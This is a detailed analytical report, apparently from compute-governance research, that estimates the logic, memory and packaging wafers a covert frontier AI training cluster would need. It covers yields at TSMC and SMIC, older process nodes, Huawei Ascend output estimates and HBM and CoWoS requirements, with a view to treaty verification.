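wafers = units / (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

For a chip with two dies, "dies per wafer" has to count complete sets of dies. A count of logic wafers should also include packaging yield, because a failed package cannot be taken apart and any good dies inside it are wasted.

Epoch AI gives 50–85% as the typical range for die yield at advanced nodes, falling as dies get larger. For the type of packaging used in the H100 it gives 95–99%, and 97% is the midpoint. With 60 gross dies per wafer, the formula gives these results:

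| Die yield | Working H100s per wafer | Wafers for the reference cluster (146,000) | Wafers for the programme target (420,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47 | 3,100 | 9,000 |
| 60% | 35 | 4,200 | 12,000 |
| 50% | 29 | 5,000 | 14,400 |
| 20% | 12 | 12,500 | 36,100 |

A leading-edge fab's yield falls roughly between the 50% and 80% rows. The 60% row may be the best single guess for a die this large, because Epoch AI's separate cost estimate for the B200 centres on 60%, with a range of 40% to 70%. That estimate is based on yields for large dies on comparable processes. The 20% row describes a fab with an immature process, which could apply to SMIC or a hidden plant. In the Poisson model, a 20% yield corresponds to about 0.2 defects per cm² if every defect is fatal, or 0.4 if half of the die is repairable.

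Packaging yield barely affects the result if the process is mature. At 80% die yield, raising packaging yield from 95% to 99% cuts the count from 3,200 wafers to 3,070. A manufacturer new to packaging could have a much lower yield. At a packaging yield of 65%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the B200, the reference cluster would take 4,700 wafers.

The number of wafers needed depends as much on choices about the training run as on anything in the fab. At 80% die yield, training in 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation cuts the number from 3,100 to 1,800, while training in 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation raises it to 4,200.

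With realistic losses, 500 missing wafers would supply about 15,000 to 23,000 H100s, or 10–16% of the reference cluster, instead of the upper limit of 43,000.

### Does the result fit real production?

Outsiders cannot check these counts against a fab's records, but they can test them indirectly against annual totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* dataset estimates how many advanced wafers four designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It leaves out other designers, including Huawei, Meta and Microsoft.

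TSMC does not publish wafer counts by node, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC took in $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At an estimated $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. The same method gives 1.28 million wafers at 3 nm for the whole year and 2.17 million at 5 nm (a category that includes the "4 nm" process used for Blackwell), for a total of about 3.4 million.

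The weak point of this estimate is the wafer price. The total would be 3.2 million wafers if every wafer had sold at the top of Epoch AI's price range, and 3.9 million if every wafer had sold at the bottom. SemiAnalysis's own estimate for 3 nm adds up to 1.19 million wafers for the year. Epoch AI's 3 nm figure is 8% higher, and Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price may be too low for some quarters.

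Epoch AI says 10% of these wafers went into AI accelerators from the four designers, up from 7.1% in 2024. Nvidia alone accounted for 7.4%. Epoch AI's cost figures imply a similar share. The four spent an estimated $7.0 billion on logic in 2025, enough for 370,000 to 400,000 wafers at $17,500 to $19,000 each. That is about 10% of Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 million wafers worldwide and 11–12% of TSMC's total. Epoch AI has elsewhere given the share as 12%, perhaps because it used a different denominator.

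We can use those wafers to test the yield assumption. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If cumulative sales grew at that rate to reach 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, about 14 million of those were sold that year. Dividing 14 million by 370,000 to 400,000 wafers gives 35 to 38 H100e per wafer, which is what an H100 wafer gives at a die yield of 60–65%.

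The inputs are too rough to expect such close agreement. Few of the chips made in 2025 were H100s, and the wafers that TSMC finished in December became chips that Nvidia sold in 2026. Some chips also did not reach customers in 2025. Epoch AI counts 600,000 to 700,000 H20s (a slowed-down version for China) stranded by US export controls, and around 700,000 H200s in stock. In the other direction, the 20 million may include chips from designers that the wafer count omits. The test would still have exposed a twofold or threefold error in the number of chips per wafer, and there is no sign of one.

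The reference cluster would have used 3,100 to 5,000 wafers, which is about 0.1% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025 and about 1% of those that went into AI chips. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers that year than all four accelerator designers combined.

AI's share of the wafers is rising quickly. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and expect it to take 86% in 2027. All the main accelerator families are moving to 3 nm at once. These percentages include host processors and networking chips as well as accelerators, and cover only one node, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's figure of one tenth. Morgan (2026) reported in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* that AI chips brought in around a third of TSMC's revenue by July 2026.

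A calculation by Chiam and colleagues gives fewer Rubin GPUs per wafer than the formula predicts. They estimate that if TSMC moved 25% of the 437,000 3 nm wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to accelerators, those 109,000 wafers would make about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips. That is only 6.4 Rubins per wafer. Like the B200, a Rubin has two very large compute dies, so a wafer holds about 30 pairs before defects, and at 60% die yield the formula would predict 17 or 18 finished chips.

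Low yield on a new product could explain part of the gap. Rubin systems also use other 3 nm chips, and the 6.4 figure may include a share of them. Chiam and colleagues list the Vera processor that accompanies the GPUs and the switches that connect the GPUs. If the figure includes these chips, the formula is right about accelerators but understates the silicon in a complete system. A treaty that tracks only accelerators would not need to count the other chips, and a secret developer could perhaps buy ordinary processors and switches on the open market.

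Even at this low figure, the reference run takes a similar number of wafers. Patel put Rubin's 16-bit speed at "5,000 or so" teraFLOP/s, five times the H100's. The run would then need about 29,000 Rubins, or 4,500 wafers at 6.4 Rubins per wafer. Patel was speaking in round numbers, and if Rubin is slower, the run would need proportionally more wafers.

### Wafers per gigawatt

Industry analysts more often measure a wafer's output by the electric power its chips draw. Several such estimates appeared in 2026 because of Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies are planning in Texas. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) puts the planned cost at $16.8 billion. Musk's eventual aim is to make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt, or 1,000 gigawatts.

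The research firm Bernstein estimated how many wafers a terawatt of computing would take, using a method described in Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*. Bernstein divided a terawatt by the power of one rack to get the number of racks, then used the number of chips per rack, the size of their dies (about 825 mm² for a GPU) and assumed yields to get the number of wafers. The result was 22.4 million wafers a year for Rubin Ultra GPUs and 2.7 million for Vera processors. Together that is about 25 million logic wafers per terawatt, or 25,000 per gigawatt. TSMC shipped 15 million wafers of all kinds in 2025, counted as 300 mm wafers.

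Tom's Hardware disputes two of Bernstein's assumptions. Bernstein assumes that a typical fab starts 50,000 wafers a month, but a leading-edge logic fab usually starts about 20,000. At that rate, the logic wafers alone would need 105 fabs. Bernstein also assumes that each fab costs $35 billion, which Tom's Hardware considers too low for a logic fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month and possibly too high for a memory fab. These are good objections to Bernstein's totals of 142 to 358 fabs and $5 trillion, but they don't affect its estimate of the number of wafers.

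Tom's Hardware then raises its count from 105 to 126 fabs to allow for an 80% yield. This adjustment looks wrong. Dividing 105 by 0.8 gives 131. Bernstein's wafer figures also already include yields, so the adjustment probably counts the same losses twice.

The uncertainty in the 25,000 comes instead from the assumed power per rack, which runs from 120 kW for Rubin to 600 kW for Rubin Ultra. Every step after the first depends on that assumption. Bernstein called the exercise "a very rough back-of-the-envelope wafer capacity calculation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims*.

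Patel's estimate is more than twice Bernstein's. Patel said a gigawatt of Rubin capacity takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 memory wafers. At 6.4 Rubins per wafer, the 55,000 wafers would give about 350,000 GPUs, or 2.8 kW for each GPU and its share of the data centre. This is consistent with the figure from Chiam and colleagues, but both figures come from SemiAnalysis, so neither independently confirms the other. Bernstein's count is for a different chip and includes only GPUs and their host processors, which may explain some of the difference.

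The formula also applies to the H100. At 1.5 kW per chip, one gigawatt powers 667,000 H100s, and making them takes 19,000 wafers at a 60% die yield.

| Estimate | What it covers | Logic wafers per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer formula, 60% die yield | H100 dies only | 19,000 |
| Bernstein | Rubin Ultra GPUs and Vera processors | 25,000 |
| Patel | a gigawatt of Rubin capacity | 61,000 |
| Bajarin, if a total | unspecified AI hardware | 50,000 |
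| Bajarin, if a monthly rate kept up for a year | unspecified AI hardware | 600,000 |

The last two rows come from an estimate that Smith, in *Terafab's 1GW AI Compute Goal Requires Massive Fab Capacity*, attributes to the analyst Ben Bajarin, that a gigawatt needs about 50,000 logic and 140,000 memory wafer starts per month. If this is taken literally to mean that a fab must sustain that rate for a year to equip one gigawatt, the estimate would be ten times Patel's figure and 24 times Bernstein's.

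Smith's article is a poor guide to what Bajarin meant. It is labeled "AI-Generated", relies on a brief social media post that it does not quote, and gets other arithmetic badly wrong. For example, it gives 500 petaFLOP/s as the output of a gigawatt of chips that do 0.5 FLOP/s per watt, which is a billion times the correct figure. Bajarin's own publications do not settle the question either. *Gigawattonomics* (Bajarin, 2026) models the cost and revenue of a gigawatt, but its public summary includes no wafer count. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) confirms only that a meaningful share of very large AI chips is lost before they become finished products.

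Bajarin's "per month" figures are very likely totals for one gigawatt. The logic and memory figures are each 18% below Patel's, which would be an odd coincidence if one analyst meant wafers and the other meant wafers per month. The monthly reading also conflicts with actual production. At 50,000 logic wafers a month for a year, a gigawatt would take 600,000, so the 400,000 at most that went into AI chips in 2025 would have equipped less than 0.7 GW. That would leave under 50 watts for each of the 14 million H100e made that year, when an H100 needs about 1,500. "Per month" makes sense only for a factory that turns out a new gigawatt every month, which would still use 50,000 logic wafers for each gigawatt.

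## How does the count change at older process nodes?

A secret producer is unlikely to have a process as good as TSMC's. Older processes have less dense transistors, so the reference run takes more wafers. Nvidia built three successive flagship accelerators on three TSMC processes, all with dies of roughly 815 mm². Comparing them gives a first idea of how many more wafers an older process needs.

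| Chip | Process | Die area | 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | Chips for the reference run | Wafers at equal yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 815 mm² | 125 | 1,160,000 | 25,000 |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 826 mm² | 312 | 464,000 | 10,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 4 nm class | 814 mm² | 989 | 146,000 | 3,100 |

The speeds are Nvidia's own ratings (a teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s). The wafer counts are based on 60 gross dies per wafer, 80% die yield and 97% packaging yield for all three chips. At 60% die yield, every count rises by a third and the ratios between them stay the same.

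By these figures, a state limited to 12 nm needs eight times as many wafers as one making H100s, and a state limited to 7 nm needs about three times as many. Both ratios are too high because they compare older chip designs with a newer one, and a state starting now would have no reason to copy a design from 2017.

### How much of the gap comes from the process?

A chip's peak speed is the product of its transistor count, the number of operations each billion transistors completes per clock cycle, and its clock speed. Nvidia's specifications are enough to work out all three.

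| | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billions) | 21.1 | 54.2 | 80 |
| Operations per tick, per billion transistors | 3,880 | 4,080 | 6,760 |
| Clock speed (GHz) | 1.53 | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| Product (teraFLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 989 |

The H100 has 3.8 times as many transistors as the V100 in the same area because it is made on a newer process. Its design also gets 1.7 times as many operations per clock cycle from each transistor. Its clock is 1.2 times as fast, partly because of the newer process and partly because Nvidia allowed it to draw 700 W, against 300 W for the V100. The process therefore explains a factor of about 4, or 4.5 if the faster clock is included, and design explains most of the rest.

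A chip with the V100's 12 nm transistors and clock speed would do 218 teraFLOP/s if it matched the H100's 6,760 operations per tick per billion transistors. The reference run would then take about 14,000 wafers, instead of 25,000 with the actual V100. The same calculation with the A100's transistors and clock speed gives 517 teraFLOP/s and about 6,000 wafers.

Those two chips are hypothetical, but a real one supports the 7 nm figure. Huawei's Ascend 910C, a 7 nm chip, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, according to Epoch AI, and does roughly 780 teraFLOP/s. That is 1.55 times as much arithmetic per square millimetre as the A100. If its maker achieved the yields in the first table, the reference run would take about 6,200 wafers.

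Number formats widen the apparent gap further. The V100's fast arithmetic units work only in 16-bit, while the H100 can also train in 8-bit. This cuts the H100's count to 1,800 wafers at 35% utilisation, and the V100 needs 14 times as many. But 8-bit arithmetic is also a design choice, and a new 12 nm chip could include it.

Memory improved as well. The V100 has at most 32 GB, less than half as much as the H100, and keeping over a million V100s at 40% utilisation would be very hard. But a new chip made on an old process could use modern memory if its maker could obtain it.

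### What about 28 nm?

The 28 nm generation matters for a hidden fab because it is about the current limit of China's own lithography systems, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. A state that could neither import lithography machines nor divert old ones might have to work at that node.

No 28 nm accelerator is comparable with the V100, so any figure is an extrapolation. Nvidia's largest 28 nm graphics die, the GM200, has 8 billion transistors on 601 mm², or 13.3 million per square millimetre. The V100 has about twice that density, at 25.9 million. The GM200 also ran at a lower clock speed, about 1.1 GHz. Scaling the V100's performance down for both density and clock speed gives 45 teraFLOP/s per chip, so the cluster would need 3.2 million chips, or 69,000 wafers. An H100-style design would reduce this to about 40,000 wafers.

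Electricity may be the bigger penalty. An H100 does 1.41 teraFLOP/s per watt of rated power, an A100 0.78 and a V100 0.42. The chips alone would draw about 100 MW in the H100 reference cluster, 185 MW in the A100 version and 350 MW in the V100 version. Servers, networking and cooling add more. The table below assumes that this extra power scales in proportion to chip power, starting from a total of 1.5 kW per H100, and that the 28 nm chip draws 300 W, like the V100.

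| Process | Wafers, older design | Wafers, H100-style design | Site power, older design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm (extrapolated) | 69,000 | 40,000 | 2,100 MW |
| 12 nm | 25,000 | 14,000 | 740 MW |
| 7 nm | 10,000 | 6,000 | 400 MW |
| 4 nm class | 3,100 | 3,100 | 220 MW |

The 28 nm row could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it still suggests that a secret programme using very old equipment would be easier to detect at the data centre than at the fab. To keep every site below the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable, a state would have to split an H100 cluster among 22 sites, a V100 cluster among 74 and the 28 nm cluster among more than 200.

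### Huawei's chips at SMIC

The other unrealistic assumption in these tables is that yields are equal. SMIC makes 7 nm chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines, and evidence on its yields is the best available guide to how a producer cut off from the leading equipment would do.

SMIC has to make its finest patterns by exposing the wafer several times with older machines. Each extra exposure raises the defect rate, according to heise. Precise alignment between exposures reduces defects, but export rules also keep ASML from selling China its most accurate systems.

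Public figures for the resulting yield are few and second-hand. The hardware news site Wccftech quotes the bank Mizuho's estimate of about 30%. In *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, Tsai and Li cite a Financial Times report of nearly 40% for the 910C, with a target of 60%.

Epoch AI uses Huawei's phone processors to illustrate how yield falls as dies get larger. If 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin dies work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. The same calculation gives 18% for a 910C die. Because the 70% is an assumption, 18% is only a plausible low case.

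The other inputs are firmer. Epoch AI uses a packaging yield of 80% for Huawei. Its production estimates imply that a 910C is worth about 0.79 H100e, and the 800 teraFLOP/s that Wccftech reports would make it 0.81. The reference run therefore takes about 185,000 910Cs. Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026) describes clusters of a similar size, around 200,000 chips, as a necessity for China's frontier labs.

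A wafer holds about 77 dies of 665 mm², enough for 38 two-die chips. At 30% die yield and 80% packaging yield, it produces 9.2 finished chips, or 7.3 H100e. The reference cluster then takes 20,000 wafers and the programme target takes 58,000.

Yield accounts for more of the increase in wafer count than the process does. With TSMC-like yields, the 910C would need 6,200 wafers, twice as many as the H100. SMIC's lower yields multiply that count by another 3.2. A foundry can raise its yield with practice, but a denser process is hard to get without new machines.

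A poor yield can cancel the advantage of a newer process. A mature 12 nm line with an 80% yield on large dies could make enough of the H100-style chips described earlier for the cluster from about 14,000 wafers, or 17,000 at Huawei's packaging yield. Both figures are lower than the number of wafers SMIC needs for the 910C at a 30% yield. A secret producer with an older line that has few defects might do better to keep using it and pay for the extra electricity.

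The 20,000-wafer estimate also assumes that a 910C cluster reaches 40% utilisation. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. Using 0.6 in place of 0.79 raises the count to 26,000 wafers. Much of that shortfall is probably low utilisation, so lowering the 40% as well would count it twice. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so 26,000 may be more realistic for a developer new to the hardware.

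### Why the weaker Ascend 950 needs fewer wafers

In 2026 Huawei moved to the Ascend 950, which has two dies of only about 400 mm². SMIC makes them on its N+3 process, which Epoch AI puts at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. The chip does 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, about half as much as an H100, so the reference run takes roughly 290,000 of them. (This assumes that its 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, as on the H100.)

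A company's next chip is rarely slower than its last. McGuire thinks the slower chip could mean that SMIC is struggling to make advanced chips at scale. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield, and the wafer arithmetic supports this. The table uses the Poisson formula, with the same defect density for both chips and 80% packaging yield.

| 910C die yield | Wafers for the reference cluster, 910C | 950 die yield at the same defect density | Wafers for the reference cluster, 950 |
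|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 33,000 | 35% | 15,000 |
| 30% | 20,000 | 48% | 11,000 |
| 40% | 15,000 | 58% | 9,100 |
| 60% | 10,000 | 74% | 7,100 |

In the 30% row, Huawei gives up about a third of each chip's speed and gets nearly twice as much computing power from each wafer. McGuire may still be right about SMIC, because the gain is this large only when defects are common. At a 60% yield on the large die, switching to the smaller one saves less than a third of the wafers. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise describes small dies joined by advanced packaging as a way for Chinese designers to reach reasonable yields.

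The 950 gains more in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 910C does not support. At 35% utilisation and the defect density of the 30% row, the reference run would take about 6,200 wafers of 950s, but still 20,000 wafers of 910Cs.

The counts for the 950 may be optimistic. N+3 is newer than the process Huawei used for the 910C and may have more defects. The 950's package also seems to contain extra dies for input and output, which the counts leave out. At least half of the 950s planned for 2026 are a version called the 950PR, which Epoch AI thinks uses slow, cheap memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt, so it would probably fall well short of 40% utilisation in training. The 950DT, with faster memory, suits training better.

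Based on a teardown of another N+3 chip, Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that SMIC has continued to improve density but remains well behind its global peers in efficiency. A cluster of Ascends would therefore probably draw more power than the equivalent number of H100s.

### How many Ascends does Huawei make?

Outsiders could calculate SMIC's yield on Ascend chips without relying on leaks if they knew how many chips it made and how many wafers it used. They don't agree on the number of chips, let alone the number of wafers.

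The lowest figure for Huawei's 2025 Ascend output comes from the US government. Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Three months later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues put the year's output at 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs, in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025). The other published figures fall between these two, including those from unnamed insiders quoted in Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

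| Source of the estimate | Ascend output in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | 200,000 chips |
| Financial Times, in Tsai and Li | 400,000 chips planned (100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs) |
| Insiders, in Bloomberg | about 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies for all Ascends |
| Mizuho, in Wccftech | over 700,000 chips |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 chips |

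Some of the disagreement arises because one estimate is in dies and the other is in chips. A 910C takes two dies and the older 910B takes one, so a million dies could make between 500,000 and a million chips, before packaging losses. The 805,000 chips in the SemiAnalysis estimate contain about 1.46 million dies. At 80% packaging yield, Huawei would have used about 1.8 million dies to make them, nearly twice the maximum that Bloomberg's sources expected.

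A larger part of the difference probably comes from how the two estimates treat dies made outside China. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls, and Patel and colleagues include chips made with them in their total. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as saying that "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000". Kessler may have meant what Chinese fabs could make, which would exclude chips assembled from TSMC's dies, but this is a guess because Kessler gave no method.

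It is unclear whether SMIC contributed much at all. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs. Even if nearly half of those had been 910Cs, Huawei's 2024 and 2025 chips together would have used no more than 2.8 million dies, including packaging losses. TSMC's 2.9 million dies could have covered all of them.

McGuire also raises the possibility that TSMC made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies and SMIC made few or none. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC logic and South Korean memory in the 910C. Patel and colleagues, however, expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many of the dies would sit unused for lack of memory. At 30% yield, that would have taken about 108,000 wafers. Their estimate was a forecast, and a teardown covers only a few chips, so the public evidence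 is consistent with almost any contribution from SMIC up to about 2.5 million dies.

This makes the yield figures less reliable too. If most 910Cs on sale contained TSMC dies, a yield reported for "the 910C" may describe a small number of SMIC wafers, or even the assembly of TSMC dies. It is also unclear whether the Financial Times figure of 40% refers to dies or to finished chips. If it already includes packaging losses, the reference cluster takes 12,000 wafers instead of 15,000.

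Analysts have also misread one another. McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected the memory shortage to limit 2025 output to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. The SemiAnalysis report actually gives 805,000 for 2025. It also estimates that Chinese memory alone could support 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, and McGuire seems to have applied that figure to 2025. As a result, McGuire presents 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published about that number as its main estimate.

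The SemiAnalysis report also contains an error. It says 20,000 SMIC wafers a month are enough for "millions of Ascend die per month", but that many wafers hold 1.5 million 910C-sized dies, of which about 460,000 would work at 30% yield. The claim would make sense if it said "per year".

### How many wafers did Huawei get from TSMC?

The diverted dies are a rare case in which outsiders can estimate the size of a real evasion. At 60% to 80% die yield, 2.9 million dies take 47,000 to 63,000 wafers. Epoch AI reports that Huawei paid roughly $500 million for the dies through a shell company, Sophgo. That is $8,000 to $10,600 a wafer, a believable price for 7 nm, so the wafer estimate and the reported payment support each other.

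SemiAnalysis's *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, October 2024) referred to thousands of wafers and called the volume relatively low compared with SMIC's production of the 910B. Less than a year later, the firm's die count implied around 50,000 wafers. Packaged as 910Cs, those dies would make about 1.16 million chips, or six reference clusters. TSMC had recorded every wafer but did not know who the customer was.

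### Forecasts for 2026

The forecasts for 2026 differ just as widely. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected output to fall below a million chips as Huawei ran out of foreign memory. Bloomberg's sources described a plan for 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new four-die chip, which together account for the 1.6 million dies they reported. McGuire assumed a million chips in the median case and two million in the aggressive one.

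Epoch AI has the most detailed estimate, with a median of 1.5 million chips worth 880,000 H100e.

| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower, not HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000, smuggled HBM for 80,000 |

The 950PR explains why this total is so much higher than the SemiAnalysis forecast. Patel and colleagues had rejected slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed the 950PR around it. Half of Epoch AI's total depends on the figure of 750,000, which RTHK (2026) attributes to two insiders who described Huawei's plans in March, a month before mass production was due to begin. Epoch AI also notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations, but the match is little confirmation if Huawei gave everyone the same number.

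Huawei publishes no production total, but it does count supernodes, systems that link 384 910Cs. CGTN (2025) reported more than 300 in use in September 2025. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the company put the number at more than 1,000 a year later. If each has its full 384 chips, the total rose from about 115,000 910Cs to 384,000. This is only a lower bound on output, because Huawei also sells the chip in smaller systems. The total fits the SemiAnalysis estimate and doesn't contradict Kessler, since the chips could have been made over several years at two foundries.

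Huxiu reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in autumn 2026 that the company sells as many Ascend chips as it can make. Xu expects the worldwide shortage of AI chips to last until about 2029, and perhaps longer in China. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that the price of a 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, mainly because memory became more expensive.

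The same article quotes another Huawei executive, Yu Chengdong, as saying that China's advanced fabs cannot meet demand for phone chips and AI chips at the same time. If so, logic wafers are scarce as well as memory, although SemiAnalysis had expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. Huawei has an interest in telling customers and suppliers that its chips are in short supply, but it would have little reason to complain about fab capacity in particular if it had idle capacity at SMIC.

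If Epoch AI's estimate is right, SMIC has to supply the dies for about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At the defect density that gives the 910C a 30% yield, this would take about 41,000 wafers. The 910Cs would need another 47,000 wafers if SMIC made all of their dies, and fewer if some used leftover TSMC dies. The 950s alone would have about 3.7 times the computing power of the reference cluster.

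## How much memory and packaging must come with the logic?

A packaging plant must join each logic die to memory before the chip can be used for training. The reference cluster of 146,000 H100s needs roughly 12,300 to 16,400 wafers of memory, about four times the number of logic wafers, and another 5,400 to 6,300 wafers for packaging. SemiAnalysis expected memory to limit Huawei's output even if SMIC made plenty of logic dies. If memory is the scarcer input, a treaty body might do better to count memory instead of logic.

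### Why training chips need HBM

An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only about 3 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it has to do about 330 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Pretraining can manage this because the chip processes many tokens at once and reuses each number it reads. This is harder when generating text. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that the chip has to read the model's parameters and its stored record of the text so far for every new token, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. This is a large part of why reinforcement learning, which involves generating text, has such low utilisation.

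HBM is fast because each stack has many connections to the processor, over 1,000 wires in recent versions. The wires must be short, so the memory has to sit right beside the logic die. There is little room there, so manufacturers stack the memory dies vertically.

ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how the South Korean company SK hynix builds a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The company starts with dies of DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers. It etches holes through the silicon, fills them with copper to carry power and data, and grinds the wafer thin. It then bonds the dies on top of a base die, which connects the stack to the processor, and tests each finished stack so that a bad one does not ruin an expensive package.

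The copper-filled holes take up space. SK hynix's DDR4, an ordinary type of DRAM, holds 85% more data per square millimetre than its HBM3, according to Patel and colleagues. Stacking also causes losses, because even if each bond succeeds 99% of the time, only 92% of eight-layer stacks survive. Finished stacks can also fail in use. Micron, the American memory maker, attributes about 17% of the unplanned interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training to HBM failures, according to TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026). A state with less reliable HBM would lose more training time to such failures.

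### How many memory wafers does the reference run take?

AnandTech's *SK Hynix Announces Its First HBM3 Memory* confirms that a 16 GB stack is eight dies high. The H100 has five of these stacks, so it carries 40 memory dies of 16 gigabits each. Patel and colleagues give the density of SK hynix's HBM3 as 0.16 gigabits per mm², which makes each die about 100 mm². Roughly 610 dies of that size fit on a wafer.

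Yields are less certain. SK hynix was close to its 80% target for HBM3E, the generation after the H100's, in May 2024, according to TrendForce's *SK Hynix Revealed Progress for HBM3e, Achieving Nearly 80% Yield* (2024). Outsiders had guessed 60–70%. Samsung's yield on the newer HBM4 has climbed from about 60% to nearly 80% in six months, according to TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026). It is unclear whether these figures cover the dies, the stacking or both. If 80% covers both, and 97% of packages survive, the count is

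146,000 × 40 / (610 × 0.80 × 0.97) ≈ 12,300 wafers

| Memory yield, dies and stacking together | DRAM wafers for the reference cluster | DRAM wafers for the programme target |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12,300 | 35,500 |
| 70% | 14,100 | 40,600 |
| 60% | 16,400 | 47,300 |

If the 80% covers only the dies, stacking losses of 8% raise the first figure to 13,400 wafers. The base dies, one per stack, would add about 1,500 more wafers.

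At equal yields, the cluster takes about four memory wafers for every logic wafer. The ratio by area is higher, at 4,000 mm² for 40 memory dies to 814 mm² for the logic die, because small dies waste less of the wafer's edge. Memory takes an even larger share of the silicon in newer chips. According to TrendForce, Micron told the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that memory covers more than eight times the area of the GPUs in a package with two GPUs and eight twelve-layer stacks. Micron sells memory and has reason to stress its importance, but the claim is believable because the package holds 96 memory dies and only two GPU dies.

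Patel's podcast figures for a gigawatt of Rubin chips give a lower ratio of 2.8 memory wafers to each logic wafer (170,000 to 61,000). The ratio is probably lower mainly because each logic wafer seems to yield so few Rubins.

### What does packaging add?

An ordinary circuit board cannot fit thousands of wires in the space between a processor and its memory. CoWoS packaging puts both on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries fine wiring. The packaging plant attaches the logic dies and memory stacks to the interposer with tiny solder bumps. According to SemiAnalysis, the plant then adds larger bumps to the back of the interposer wafer, cuts the wafer into individual packages, and mounts each on a base called a substrate.

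The number of packages per wafer depends on the size of the interposer. The H100's logic die and six memory positions (one filled by a dummy) cover about 1,540 mm², using Epoch AI's footprint of 11 × 11 mm per stack. The interposer must be slightly bigger to leave gaps between them. An earlier interposer from TSMC and Broadcom, which Casas described for Wccftech, also had room for six stacks and measured about 1,700 mm². The formula used earlier for logic dies gives 24 interposers of that size per wafer, and a direct count of 52 × 33 mm rectangles gives 28. At 97% packaging yield, the reference cluster therefore needs 5,400 to 6,300 packaging wafers, and the programme target needs 15,500 to 18,000.

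Production totals suggest that the interposer arithmetic, which gives 23 to 27 H100e per packaging wafer, is about right. Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. Assuming steady growth, capacity for all of 2025 was about 645,000 wafers. If that year's accelerators totaled 14 million H100e, each packaging wafer carried at least 22 H100e.

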